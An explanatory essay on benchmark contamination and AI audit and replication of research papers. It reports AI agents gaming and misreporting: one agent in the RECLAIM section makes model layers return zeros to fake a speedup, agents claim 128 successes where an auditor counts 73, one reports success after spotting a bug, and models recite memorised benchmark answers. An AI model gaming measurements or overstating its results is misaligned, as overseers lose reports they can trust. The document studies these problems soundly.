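SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of AI programming. OpenAI released it in 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an older test, with 500 tasks from real problem reports in 12 public software projects. The model gets the project's code and the report, and its fix has to pass tests that it can't see. The projects are public, so the original fixes are too. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that Epoch deletes each project's later history before a run so that models can't look up the answer. Deleting the history doesn't help if a model has already seen the answer in training.

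In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons, one of which is flawed tasks. Engineers audited 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's models often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly hidden tests that rejected correct fixes or checked for things the task had not mentioned. That is about 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the whole test, compared with Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. A model that failed those tasks and solved all the others would score about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

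The other reason was leakage. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests depended on a setting called "edit_only", which the task description did not explicitly require. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. All three could reproduce the human fix or specific wording from some tasks. Google's model did so once when given only the task's ID.

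This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the answers. But OpenAI did not publish how many tasks the models could recite or how many points this added to their scores. Its conclusion that rising scores increasingly reflect exposure to the test is reasonable, but it is based more on individual cases than on measurement.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of leakage. It later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The best score had by then reached 80.3%, so at least ten points must have come from broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks had tests so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass.

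### When reusing a test set does little harm

The best evidence that reusing test sets can be fairly harmless comes from image recognition. By 2019, researchers had spent almost a decade comparing models on the same two test sets, ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10, and many feared that the models had become fitted to those particular images. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could, using the same image sources and giving labellers the same instructions.

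Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The drop has three possible causes, which Recht and colleagues separate with an identity:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

L is the error rate, S and S′ are the old and new test sets, and D and D′ are the populations of images they were drawn from. L_S − L_D is the effect of fitting models to the old test set. L_D − L_D′ is the difference in difficulty between the two populations. L_D′ − L_S′ is due to chance, and for 10,000 new ImageNet images it should be no more than about one percentage point.

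For a single model, nobody can separate overuse from difficulty. But if overuse were the main cause, newer models should have lost more, because they came after more years of tuning on the same images. They lost slightly less. On ImageNet the new accuracy was roughly

new = 1.11 × old − 20.2

with both in percentage points. Each point gained on the old test set was therefore worth about 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking of the models barely changed. A method from before the rise of neural networks lost 11.0 points, about as much as one of the best networks, which lost 10.7. Recht and colleagues could also restore the original scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of the new images. They conclude that the new images were slightly harder and that overuse is an unlikely explanation.

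This suggests that test scores are useful for ranking models but much less reliable for measuring how accurate a model is, since a careful repeat of the same procedure lowered accuracy by more than ten points.

The result also depends on how the test set affected the models. Researchers used ImageNet scores to choose between models and settings, but did not train the models on the test images. A language model trained on test questions has received far more information than a score. Leakage can also make the ranking of models wrong by helping some more than others, as it helped random forests more than logistic regression in the civil war data.

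The test set also has to be much larger than the 30-question mathematics contests, where chance can change how models rank, and its scoring has to be accurate. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added stricter hidden tests to half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and all of the top 30 agents changed rank. This happened because the old tests had accepted fixes that the new ones rejected, not because of leakage.

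Recht and colleagues studied models that people had developed over about a decade. An AI agent that scores thousands of variants on one test set could overfit to it much faster, and their result doesn't cover that case.

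## Three machine audits of published papers

Kapoor and Narayanan had to go through code and data to find the leaks in the civil war studies, and few reviewers have time for that. Language models can read papers and code quickly and cheaply, so researchers have begun using them to audit published work on a large scale. One audit checked the text of 2,500 papers, another compared 100 papers with their code, and a public challenge tasked agents with repeating the experiments in more than 2,000 papers.

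### Mistakes in the text

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, built a checker on OpenAI's GPT-5 and ran it on a random sample of papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and the journal TMLR. The checker looks only for mistakes with a clear right answer, such as a wrong formula, an invalid step in a proof or a table that contradicts the text. One copy of GPT-5 reads the paper and lists possible mistakes. Another copy rechecks the list, removes those it judges to be false alarms and marks some of the rest as potentially substantive, meaning they could change results, alter how readers interpret them or confuse a typical reader. The team told both copies to ignore experimental design, novelty and writing quality. Checking a paper costs less than 50 cents.

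| Venue | Papers | Mistakes flagged per paper | Papers with a potentially substantive mistake | Change in mistakes per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 1,600 | 4.49 | 23.8% | 4.1 in 2018, 5.2 in 2025 |
| NeurIPS | 500 | 4.68 | 30.8% | 3.8 in 2021, 5.9 in 2025 |
| TMLR | 400 | 5.28 | 36.0% | 5.0 in 2022–23, 5.5 in 2025 |

The 2,500 papers averaged 4.66 flagged mistakes each, and only 19 had none. Of the mistakes, 54% were in mathematics and 31% were in explanations or definitions. Only 9% (about 0.4 per paper) were in tables and figures, where most experimental results appear.

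Many of the mistakes are small. One robotics paper gave the number of optimisation steps as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table. Someone repeating the experiment would have to guess which was right, but the paper's conclusions may not depend on the number of steps.

Other errors are serious. A 2020 paper on control theory used a ratio between two probability distributions that does not exist when one of them assigns all its probability to a single action in a continuous range. Three of the paper's four main theoretical results depended on that ratio.

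A 2021 paper claimed to prove that, under certain conditions, its neural network never gives two different graphs the same final description. The checker found a gap in the proof, and the human reviewer then showed that the theorem was false. In the counterexample, each graph has two unconnected points, with the values 0 and 2 in one graph and 1 and 3 in the other. A processing step that satisfies the theorem's conditions swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3. The network then pools the values from before and after the step without regard to order, so both graphs get the same final description, 0, 1, 2, 3.

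The rise at NeurIPS is too large to be chance, but its cause is less clear. In 2024, NeurIPS began requiring authors to put appendices in the main file, so recent files contain more text to check. Bianchi and colleagues repeated the analysis on the first ten pages of each NeurIPS paper and still found an increase. This controls for length, but ten pages with more equations still contain more places to make mistakes. An error rate per equation or per reported number would better show whether authors have become less accurate.

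### How many of the flagged mistakes are real

False alarms raise a checker's count of mistakes, and missed mistakes lower it. Precision is the share of flagged mistakes that are real, so it is low when many flags are false alarms. Recall is the share of real mistakes that the checker flags, so it is low when the checker misses many.

To measure precision, team members reviewed all 316 flagged mistakes in 60 papers picked at random from those with at least one potentially substantive flag. They confirmed 263, or 83.2%. The false alarms typically came from unusual notation or errors in PDF-to-text conversion. In one paper, the conversion dropped a square root, so a correct rate of 1/√n became an incorrect 1/n.

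Recall is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of the mistakes in a real paper. The team took five papers by its own members, made three copies of each and planted six mistakes in every copy. Over three runs, the checker found an average of 60% of the 90 planted mistakes. It found 67% of those in mathematics and 54% of those in cross-references.

With both figures, the count can be corrected:

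real mistakes per paper = flagged × precision / recall = 4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60 ≈ 6.5

Removing false alarms lowers the count to 3.9, and allowing for missed mistakes raises it to 6.5. The two effects would cancel only if precision and recall were equal.

The estimate of 6.5 may still be too low. Authors and reviewers have already missed the mistakes that remain in published papers, so these are probably harder to spot than planted ones. If the checker finds only 30% of them, the true average is about 13. The estimate could also be too high, because all 60 papers in the precision test had a potentially substantive flag. Only about 27% of the full sample had one, and precision may be lower in the rest.

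The 99.2% of papers with a flag is not a reliable estimate of the share with a mistake, because flawless papers can be flagged too. The 60 papers had 53 false alarms, or about 0.9 each. If false alarms are equally common in flawless papers and occur independently, a flawless paper has about a 59% chance of at least one flag. A checker that flagged every sentence would have perfect recall but be useless, and *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), which measures how well such systems work, warns against trusting a recall figure without the false-positive rate.

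It is less certain how serious the mistakes are than whether they are mistakes. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the human reviewers called 86 substantive and the checker called 76 substantive, but only 62 were on both lists. The reviewers also disagreed among themselves. The shares of papers with a substantive mistake, from 24% to 36%, depend on this judgement. Multiplying those shares by 83.2% would not correct them, because that figure applies to individual mistakes rather than to papers.

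The checker can also suggest corrections. The team tested it on 240 confirmed mistakes, and it proposed 207 fixes, of which 157 were right. It therefore correctly fixed 65% of the mistakes. The abstract reports correct fixes for 75.8% of the mistakes it identified, but that figure is the share of proposed fixes that were right.

### Comparing papers with their code

AuditOwl, the system that Iversen and colleagues used to audit NeurIPS 2025, looks for places where a paper describes something its code doesn't do, which can happen even when the paper has no contradictions. The team randomly selected 100 experimental papers from the main programme. An agent compared each paper's claims with its code, and a separate pass then tried to refute the agent's findings. Each finding cites specific places in the paper and the code, and the agent also wrote small programs to check about half of the findings.

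AuditOwl reported 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers with code, a median of seven per paper. It rated 388 of them (64%) as high or medium severity. Most involved missing code or a method that worked differently from its description, but others were programming bugs or serious methodological problems.

Eleven machine learning researchers assessed 120 of the findings, from 30 papers. They judged two (1.7%) to be incorrect and another ten to be trivial. With so few cases, the true rate of incorrect findings could plausibly be as high as 6%, but this is still a better record than GPT-5's on text. The tasks differ, though, because confirming that a file is missing is usually easier than confirming that a proof is invalid.

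Trying to refute each finding also improves precision, but it probably removes some real problems along with the false ones. Two other studies suggest that such systems miss many problems.

*SciCoQA* (2026) tests whether language models can find places where a paper and its code disagree. It excludes missing code, different hyperparameters and bugs unrelated to what the paper describes. *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI*, a talk at Stanford, reports a best recall of 46.7% on SciCoQA's 92 real discrepancies. AuditOwl may do better on missing code, which is easier to notice, but there is little reason to expect near-perfect recall on subtler mismatches.

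*ReproRepo* (2026) tests whether AI can find problems with papers' materials that people have reported on GitHub, a site for sharing code. For papers from ICLR 2026, GPT-5.5 identified the general area of 58% of the reported problems, but found only 25% under a stricter measure. When it had the code but not the paper, the figures were 57% and 21%. It could therefore identify the general area almost as often from the code alone, while having the paper helped slightly in identifying the specific problem.

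AuditOwl located the code behind every traced result in only 8% of papers. A paper is excluded from that share if the code for even one result is missing, so the share could be this low even if authors release most of their code. For example, if papers had ten results each, and each result had an independent 80% chance of coming with its code, only 11% of papers would have code for all ten. Still, someone who wants to rerun a whole paper will usually have to write part of the code.

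### Repeating ICML papers in 19 days

The Hugging Face challenge, which ran from 15 July to 2 August 2026, went beyond inspecting code. Abid counts 1,221 participants, whose agents produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 ICML papers. A logbook is a public record of the commands, code and results for each claim. An automated judge then gave a verdict on every claim.

| Result | Papers |
|---|---|
| At least one claim verified | 51% |
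| Fully reproduced | 266 (12%) |
| At least one claim falsified or contested | 23% |
| Conflicting results from different teams | 242 (11%) |

These groups overlap, and at least 26% of the papers had no claim that was verified, falsified or contested. Many of the inconclusive results were due to missing materials or experiments that were too small.

Some of the flaws that the agents found were real. Abid lists four that reviewers confirmed:

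- A theorem about robustness was wrong.
- Short experiments had missed counterexamples that appeared only in longer runs.
- The loss function, the quantity that training tries to minimise, was different in the code and in the theory.
- Padding tokens, the filler that makes texts in a batch equally long, had distorted an evaluation.

The organisers contacted authors about their findings, and some confirmed problems and began correcting them. A text checker might have caught the faulty theorem, and a code audit might have caught the faulty loss function, but the delayed counterexamples show why it helps to run an experiment for longer than the original team did.

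The 23% can't serve as an error rate for ICML papers because reviewers disproved some of the other falsifications. Bianchi and colleagues measured their checker's precision on a random sample, but nobody has done the same for the judge's verdicts. Hugging Face promised that people would review the winners' logbooks, but those are a small and unusual part of the total.

Conflicts between teams give some idea of how unreliable a single verdict can be. When ProCreations, who was second on the leaderboard, posted about the result, a commenter rebuilt the scores from the public records and found 405 claims, in 240 papers, with both verified and falsified verdicts. ProCreations had falsified 267 claims, and other participants' agents had verified 142 of them (53%).

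One of these disagreements was over Corollary 5.6, a mathematical statement about a range of values of α that includes the endpoint, 2/3. ProCreations' agent tested the endpoint at 60 widths and found that the statement failed there. Another participant's agent tested four values of α from 0.1 to 0.5 at three widths and found that the statement held. It also saw a failure at 0.66, close to the endpoint, but attributed it to slow convergence. The judge accepted both conclusions.

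The falsification is better evidence, since a claim about a whole range is false if it fails at one point in the range. But the judge, a language model called GLM-5.2, assessed each logbook on its own evidence and did not compare the two. A "verified" verdict therefore means that a logbook's evidence supports its conclusion, but doesn't establish that the claim is true.

Abid gives 35,908 claims, which would be about 16 for each of the 2,226 papers, but the two leading participants had only about five claims judged per logbook. If other logbooks were similar, the total probably includes repeated checks of the same claims, or claims from papers that nobody tried.

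### Points and small substitutes

The scoring rules affected which experiments were worth running. According to the commenter's reconstruction, verifying or falsifying a claim earned two points, a "toy" result from an experiment much smaller than the original earned one, and an inconclusive result earned none.

Giving equal points for verifying and falsifying is sensible because a participant gains nothing by favoring one answer. Publication usually rewards positive results, and human replicators have often had trouble publishing failed replications. But under this scoring, an agent with ambiguous evidence could earn two points by persuading the judge of either conclusion, and none by admitting that it could not tell.

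The rules also rewarded volume. The leader submitted 363 logbooks in 19 days, and ProCreations submitted 352, which together made up about a tenth of all the logbooks.

| Participant | Verified | Falsified | Toy | Inconclusive | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ai-sherpa | 1,770 | 160 | 3 | 8 | 3,863 |
| ProCreations | 1,614 | 267 | 43 | 18 | 3,805 |

The 58-point gap came almost entirely from toy and inconclusive results. ProCreations' careful test of the endpoint earned the same two points as the weaker test that missed the problem. The organisers offset this slightly by offering $500 in computing credits for the best falsification or negative result. They awarded that prize for the quality of a single logbook.

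The leader reached a full verdict on 99% of its claims and ProCreations on 97%, while almost half of all the papers in the challenge had no verified claim. The leaders may have been more skilled, chosen easier papers or presented their evidence more persuasively. The verdicts alone don't show which explanation is right, just as Raff's success rate didn't show how much depended on the soundness of the papers and how much on Raff's own skill.

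Most participants had little money for computing. Hugging Face offered $20 of credit to the first 750 people who joined and asked for it, so at least 471 participants received none. Twenty dollars pays for a few hours on a high-end graphics card, far less than many of the original experiments would have needed.

Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* therefore allowed agents to substitute smaller experiments or different models. An agent had to run a substantial experiment where feasible. Otherwise, it could run a toy version if it labelled the result as such and explained what had prevented a larger test. It could also replace a commercial model with a similar open one if the model was not the paper's contribution, and this did not count as a toy experiment. Allowing this is practical because companies withdraw their models, but if the finding fails with the new model, the cause could be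 the substitution rather than a mistake in the paper.

Some substitute experiments hardly tested the paper. JIghomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, worked on a paper about processing long texts in segments. In the experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 had two attempts at each of ten mathematics problems and solved three. This measures how well Claude solves short problems and has almost no bearing on a method for long texts. The logbook nevertheless contains an estimate that it would earn two points for toy results.

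Other participants reported negative results from reduced experiments. One collection on Hugging Face reports that an 18% result for matching images of places taken from different viewpoints "does not reproduce at reduced scale". The result could still hold at full scale, because a method may need more data or a larger model before it works. Small experiments can also overstate a gain. Wen and colleagues found that the best new optimisers had a larger advantage on small models than on a larger one, so a small replication could have confirmed a gain that mostly disappears at full size.

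### Which errors each audit can find

What each audit can detect depends mainly on the materials the AI had and what it did with them.

| Error | Text check | Code audit | Repeated experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid proof | Often | Rarely | Sometimes, through a counterexample |
| Code that differs from the paper | No | Often | Often, if the agent reads the code |
| Wrong result in a table | Only if something else in the paper contradicts it | Sometimes | Yes, if the repeat is close enough to the original |
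| Leakage | Only if the paper describes the faulty step | Often, if the code includes data preparation | Only if the agent looks for it |
| Weakly tuned comparison method | No | Sometimes, from the settings in the code | Only if the agent retunes the method |
| Unreported runs | No | Rarely | Only indirectly |

The civil war studies show why one kind of check is not enough. A text checker would have missed the leaks, and an agent that only reran the code would have verified the results. A code audit had the best chance of finding the leaks, although in two of the studies the leak was already in the data file.

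*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* makes a similar point about automatic checks that trace a reported number back to the file that produced it. These checks confirm that the materials are consistent with each other, but the result can still be wrong when they are.

Selective reporting is the hardest to catch, because authors rarely release the runs they left out. A text checker would find nothing wrong with a table that accurately reports the best of fifty runs. If a repeat with new random starts scores lower than the paper reported, the original may have been a lucky run, but the difference may also come from different software or an unstated setting.

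The audits also largely miss weak comparison methods. Bianchi and colleagues excluded experimental design from their checker's task so that every flagged mistake would have a clear right answer. This made the results easier to verify, but it left out unfair comparisons, which are behind much of the apparent progress in recommender systems. Rerunning an experiment doesn't reveal this problem either, because it repeats the same comparison.

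The counts from the three audits can't be ranked or added together because they measure different things. The 4.66 flagged mistakes per paper include wrong cross-references, AuditOwl's median of seven discrepancies includes missing code, and the challenge's 23% includes any paper with at least one claim that an agent disputes. A paper can have several of these problems and still reach the right conclusion.

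### Running code during peer review

Conferences have started to use AI checks before publication, when authors can still correct their work. The talk *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* notes that the AAAI conference gave 22,977 papers an additional AI review for its 2026 meeting. But according to the talk, reviews that run the numerical experiments had not yet scaled.

*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes an audit that includes running code. Authors first fill in a table linking each experimental figure or table in the main text to the code that should produce it. An agent then inspects the code, runs it where feasible and compares the output with the paper. In one example, the program ran without errors but its results did not match the published ones.

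A reviewer must approve a problem before the authors have to answer it, and the agent then checks the revised code. This should help with two weaknesses of the other audits, because the authors supply instructions that agents otherwise have to guess, and human approval removes some false alarms before the authors spend time on them. This process goes further than the NeurIPS checklist, whose answers reviewers rarely verify. The conference still limits how much each audit can spend, and the agent lists the results it could not check as unverified.

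## How often AI agents reproduce published results

Participants in the ICML 2026 challenge chose their own papers and often scaled down the experiments, so their verdicts don't give a reliable success rate for agents. Salunkhe and colleagues designed RECLAIM to measure that rate by giving every agent the same papers, targets and tools.

### How RECLAIM works

The team randomly sampled 1,000 papers from NeurIPS 2025. A language model identified each paper's central claim and searched for its code, data and trained model. People checked the model's results for 200 papers, and the team kept 100. The team excluded theoretical papers, papers that depend on paid commercial models, and experiments that would need more than 96 hours on an H100, a high-end graphics card.

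What the authors had released determines a paper's tier:

- Run (34 papers): the authors released code, data and the trained model, so the agent only has to run them.
- Retrain (33 papers): the trained model is missing, so the agent has to train it.
- Reimplement (33 papers): the code is missing, so the agent has to write it from the paper.

The agent gets the paper, the target result and links to the released materials, but has to work out which settings produce that result. It has up to 300 rounds of actions and can use up to 8, 32 or 96 H100-hours, depending on the estimated compute the experiment needs.

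Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, then audits the run. It treats the agent's claims as unproven, traces each number to the command that produced it and gives a score from 0 to 10, with 8 or more counting as a success. Three people also graded the runs, one person per run, without seeing the auditor's scores. Measured against their grades, the auditor's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.82. The auditor passed 73 runs. If the people passed about as many, then about 60 runs passed both reviews. The overall success rate is therefore more trustworthy than any single verdict.

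### One target from claim to verdict

SharpZO is a method for adapting a model that handles images and text to a new task. Its inventors claim that it improves results while only running the model forwards, without the backward calculation that training normally needs. RECLAIM reduces this claim to one number, 79.42% accuracy on the satellite photographs mentioned earlier, after training on 16 photographs of each kind of land. The paper is in the Run tier. Its experiment should take about four minutes on an H100, and the agent has eight hours.

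For a target like this, a run's result must fall within the margin stated in the paper or, if there is none, within 5% of the target. Under the 5% rule, anything from 75.4% to 83.4% would pass. An agent that ran SharpZO once on the full test set and got 80% would score 9, or 10 if it had fixed the random seed or averaged several runs. A faithful run that got 70% would count as a partial result and score 6. An agent that copied 79.42% from the paper and presented it as a measurement would score 0.

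The SharpZO paper claims that its method is an improvement, but the target is a single number that includes no other method, so a run can pass without testing that claim. Of the 100 targets, 62 are single numbers like this one, and only 21 require the agent to show that the new method beats a comparison method.

In another paper, an agent reproduced the score but only a small part of the improvement. The paper proposes LayerNorm Scaling, a change to the design of language models, and reports a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, so lower is better) of 25.76 with the change and 26.73 without it. Both numbers are within 5% of the target, so even the old design could have passed on the number alone. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the most successful agent in the test, first had to fix a capitalization mismatch in the released code that kept the new method from running. It then trained each design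 once and got 24.93 with the change and 25.07 without it, a gap of 0.14 compared with 0.97 in the paper. The auditor gave the run an 8 and noted the narrower gap.

### Success rates with and without code

| Agent | Run | Retrain | Reimplement | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 (41%) | 9 (27%) | 4 (12%) | 27% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 9 (26%) | 9 (27%) | 5 (15%) | 23% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 5 (15%) | 6 (18%) | 2 (6%) | 13% |
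| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 (9%) | 5 (15%) | 2 (6%) | 10% |
| All four | 23% | 22% | 10% | 18% |

The best success rates in the three tiers are 41%, 27% and 15%. These rates are imprecise. For example, the 41% is 14 successes in 34 papers, which is compatible with an underlying rate from about 26% to 58%. Across all four agents, having the trained model made almost no difference, while having the code roughly doubled the success rate. Experiment size may explain some of the doubling, since eight of the 33 Reimplement papers needed more than 32 H100-hours and none of the Run papers did.

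The agents claimed success in 128 runs, but the auditor counted only 73 successes. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successes and the auditor counted 10, though DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed only 19 and the auditor counted 27. The auditor also gave 55 runs a zero for breaches of integrity. In one of them, MiniMax-M2.7 was testing a way to speed up a language model by replacing the calculation in some of its layers with one that takes less compute. When a faithful implementation wasn't fast enough, the agent made those layers return zeros, which was even faster, and measured that speed instead.

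### Why runs failed

Failed runs used an average of 29% of their computing allowance. The allowances were generous, since the team estimated that running every target experiment once would have used about 45% of the total. But the agents used only 18%, roughly two fifths of what the experiments should have needed. The shortfall was largest for the 12 papers that required the most computing, at least 32 H100-hours each. The agents spent an average of six hours on these papers and succeeded in one of 48 runs. Salunkhe and colleagues suspect that experiments that need more computing are also more complicated.

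In one failed run, MiniMax-M2.7 scored 39% on a test of arithmetic word problems, compared with about 46% in the paper. It considered running a fuller test that would have taken about two H100-hours, but stopped without running it, even though it had 31 H100-hours left. It reported the shortfall. The agent may not have been at fault, because the test file the authors released had 200 problems instead of the 300 described in the paper.

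A language model labeled most runs by their main outcome. The table compares the two weaker agents (Qwen3.6-27B and MiniMax-M2.7) with the two stronger ones, using 200 runs from each group.

| Main outcome | Weaker agents | Stronger agents |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the result | 23 | 49 |
| Ran the experiment faithfully but missed the tolerance | 23 | 53 |
| Wrote its own version of the method without checking it | 43 | 20 |
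| Ran a different experiment | 27 | 19 |
| Used the wrong model, data or test set | 17 | 21 |
| Stopped before getting a number | 25 | 6 |
| Could not get the software to work | 19 | 5 |
| Never started an experiment | 6 | 7 |
| Reported a number from the released files | 5 | 4 |
| No label | 12 | 16 |

The most common agent error was reimplementing a method without checking any part of it against the paper. In one such run, the agent's version of the comparison method reached 54.2%, compared with 61.4% in the paper. The agent recorded the gap but kept building on its own version. The stronger agents made this error less than half as often as the weaker ones and had far less trouble with software, but they used the wrong model or data about as often.

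Some agents found the problem and still drew the wrong conclusion. Qwen3.6-27B had to test a route-planning method with one component switched off, but the released program treated "False" as true and left it on. The agent identified this error but concluded one step later that it had been running the right version, and reported success.

Faithful runs that missed the tolerance were more than twice as common among the stronger agents, presumably because these agents get far enough to produce a real measurement. Such a miss isn't necessarily the agent's fault, so as agents improve, it becomes harder to tell whether the agent failed or the published result doesn't hold.

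### How far the RECLAIM rates apply

Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so the rates are weak evidence of how well the strongest public models would do. Each agent also had only one try at each paper. In *From Reproduction to Replication*, Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2026) hid parts of the code behind machine learning papers and had agents fill in the gaps, and the agents did much better with five tries than with one. Some of the failures in RECLAIM also occurred because its computers used a type of processor that some software packages don't support.

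These limits all suggest that better agents in better conditions would beat 41%. However, all four models came out after the papers, so they may have seen the released code in training, which could have inflated the 41% figure.

### CORE-Bench and code that already works

Stronger agents have done much better at rerunning code, though on easier material. In the hardest version of CORE-Bench, an agent gets a paper's code, data and basic instructions and must reproduce the paper's results. The papers come from computer science, medicine and the social sciences. On 3 December 2025, Sayash Kapoor, one of the benchmark's creators, announced that *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

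Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78% on the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard with *Claude Code*, the software that let it run commands. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, scored 47% with the same software. According to the leaderboard, Opus 4.5 did far worse with the benchmark makers' own software, and part of the improvement came from correcting grading errors by hand. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes how the makers have since fixed flaws in the benchmark and added 19 tasks from fields such as physics and engineering.

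CORE-Bench contains only papers whose results people could reproduce from the code, while RECLAIM's Run tier includes papers with code even if the code doesn't reproduce the published result. This difference could explain part of the gap between 78% and 41%, and the stronger model could explain the rest.

### PaperBench and its human score

The human baseline mentioned earlier comes from *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), in which agents had to reproduce 20 ICML 2024 papers without the authors' code. The original authors helped write a marking scheme with 8,316 requirements. Each requirement concerns the code, whether it ran, or whether the results match. The score is the weighted share of requirements met, so a score of 41% doesn't mean 41% of the papers replicated.

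In the main test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, mostly because it tended to stop early. When the team removed its ability to stop and told it to work in small steps, o1 scored 24.4%.

For the human score, the team recruited eight people who had or were working towards a PhD in machine learning, and assigned each person the papers they felt most confident about. Three people attempted each of four papers, and after a week only the best attempt at each paper continued. On the three papers whose attempts lasted long enough, the best attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, and o1 scored 26.6%. The agent was ahead at first, but its score barely rose after the first hour, and people overtook it after about a day.

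This comparison favours the people because their score is the best of three attempts at papers that suited them, while o1's is an average over three runs. They could also use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, so their score doesn't measure what people can do unaided.

Newer scores on the full benchmark are hard to find, perhaps because testing o1 on all 20 papers cost over $9,000, including grading. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025), for example, uses the cheaper Code-Dev version, in which the grader reads the code without running it. o1 had already scored 43.4% on that version, so a Code-Dev score above the human score of 41.4% on the full benchmark does not show that an agent has overtaken people.

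### Faraday, an agent trained to replicate

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) trains a model specifically for replication, whereas the other benchmarks test general-purpose models. The agent, Faraday, is a fairly small model that gives instructions to a much larger coding agent, GPT-5.5. In each task, it gets a well-known paper with one results figure removed and has 60 minutes, on a seventh of a graphics card, to recreate the figure by running its own experiment. Most original experiments are too big for that, so the agent has to choose a smaller one that still tests the claim. A judge built on GPT-5.5 scores each attempt on scientific rigour and on how closely the figure matches the original, and Faraday learns from the scores.

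Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine learning tasks, but it had trained on those tasks. On new tasks, from papers that apply AI to other sciences, it beat both on 60%. Some of its best attempts avoided shortcuts that the other agents took. In one task, the original researchers had trained a network to produce a regular rhythm. When training failed, Faraday's coding agent began setting the network's values by hand. Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network.

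It is less clear that people would see the same advantage. The judge's rankings correlated only weakly with those of human experts (0.19, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). However, two experts didn't agree much with each other either (0.30), and the team had deliberately picked tasks on which two versions of the judge disagreed. In a second study, experts preferred Faraday in 29 of 41 cases, but these were cases where the judge had already scored Faraday well ahead. Since Faraday trained on this judge's scores, some of its lead may come from learning to produce work that this judge scores highly.

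The experts ranked the attempts but did not try to replicate the papers themselves. The scores measure quality rather than success, so they can't be converted into a share of papers replicated.

### Why 41% and 63.5% are not comparable

It is tempting to set RECLAIM's 41% against the 63.5% of papers that Raff replicated. Almost everything about the two tests was different.

| | Raff | RECLAIM |
|---|---|---|
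| Papers | 255 from 1984 to 2017, mostly needing only a desktop computer | 100 from NeurIPS 2025, needing up to 96 H100-hours |
| Choice of papers | Raff's interests and the needs of a software library | Random sample, filtered by materials and cost |
| Authors' code | Not used | Available for 67 papers |
| Time | Up to four and a half years | One session of up to 300 rounds |
| Questions to authors | Sometimes | Never |
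| Needed to pass | At least 75% of the paper's claims | One result |
| Who judged | Raff | A separate model that checked the logs |

Raff never used the authors' code, so the closest RECLAIM figure is the 15% for papers without code. Using that figure makes the gap much wider, but still doesn't show how much of it is due to skill. Raff could also put a paper aside and come back to it months later. RECLAIM's pass rule is easier in one way, because it requires confirming one result rather than most of a paper, but stricter in another, because an auditor who distrusts every number checks the work, while Raff graded his own.

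### What a fair comparison would need

For a fair comparison, people and agents would have to attempt the same papers with the same materials, targets and computers, and graders shouldn't know who did the work. Both sides should get several attempts at each paper, and the score should count either every attempt or only the best one, with the same rule for both sides. The organisers would need to assign papers at random, record working hours and cost, and decide whether people may use AI. If they banned it, the comparison would measure unaided human skill, but few researchers now work without AI.

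The set of papers used to test a replicator should include both confirmed and faulty ones, so that the replicator's skill can be separated from the quality of the papers. Raff's data did not allow this. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents only on confirmed papers. These were 48 social science papers whose results others had reproduced by running the original code. The agents got the data and a description of the methods, but not the code or the results. More than 80% of the best agent's estimates were within 1.96 standard errors of the originals. Kohler and colleagues traced the errors mostly to gaps in the papers' descriptions and less often to the agents.

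The main obstacle is the amount of human labour required. If three people each spent 48 hours on each of RECLAIM's 100 papers, the total would be 14,400 hours, or about seven years of full-time work for one person. The agents' runs cost $4,835 in total. A smaller trial would be cheaper but might be inconclusive. With 30 papers and one attempt per side, the measured difference in success rates could be off by about 25 percentage points either way. With 100 papers, the margin would be about 14 points, and having both sides attempt the same papers would narrow it somewhat.

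## Errors in research papers written by AI systems

Mistakes are much easier to miss when an AI system picks its own method, runs its own experiments and writes its own paper than when it repeats a published experiment. Nobody knows the right answer in advance, so there is no published number to check the result against.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four faults: choosing easy test data, leakage, choosing flattering measures and selective reporting. Agent Laboratory carries out a project in steps, from reading the literature to writing the report. The AI Scientist v2 tries many versions of an experiment and keeps the most promising.

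### Four faults in two research systems

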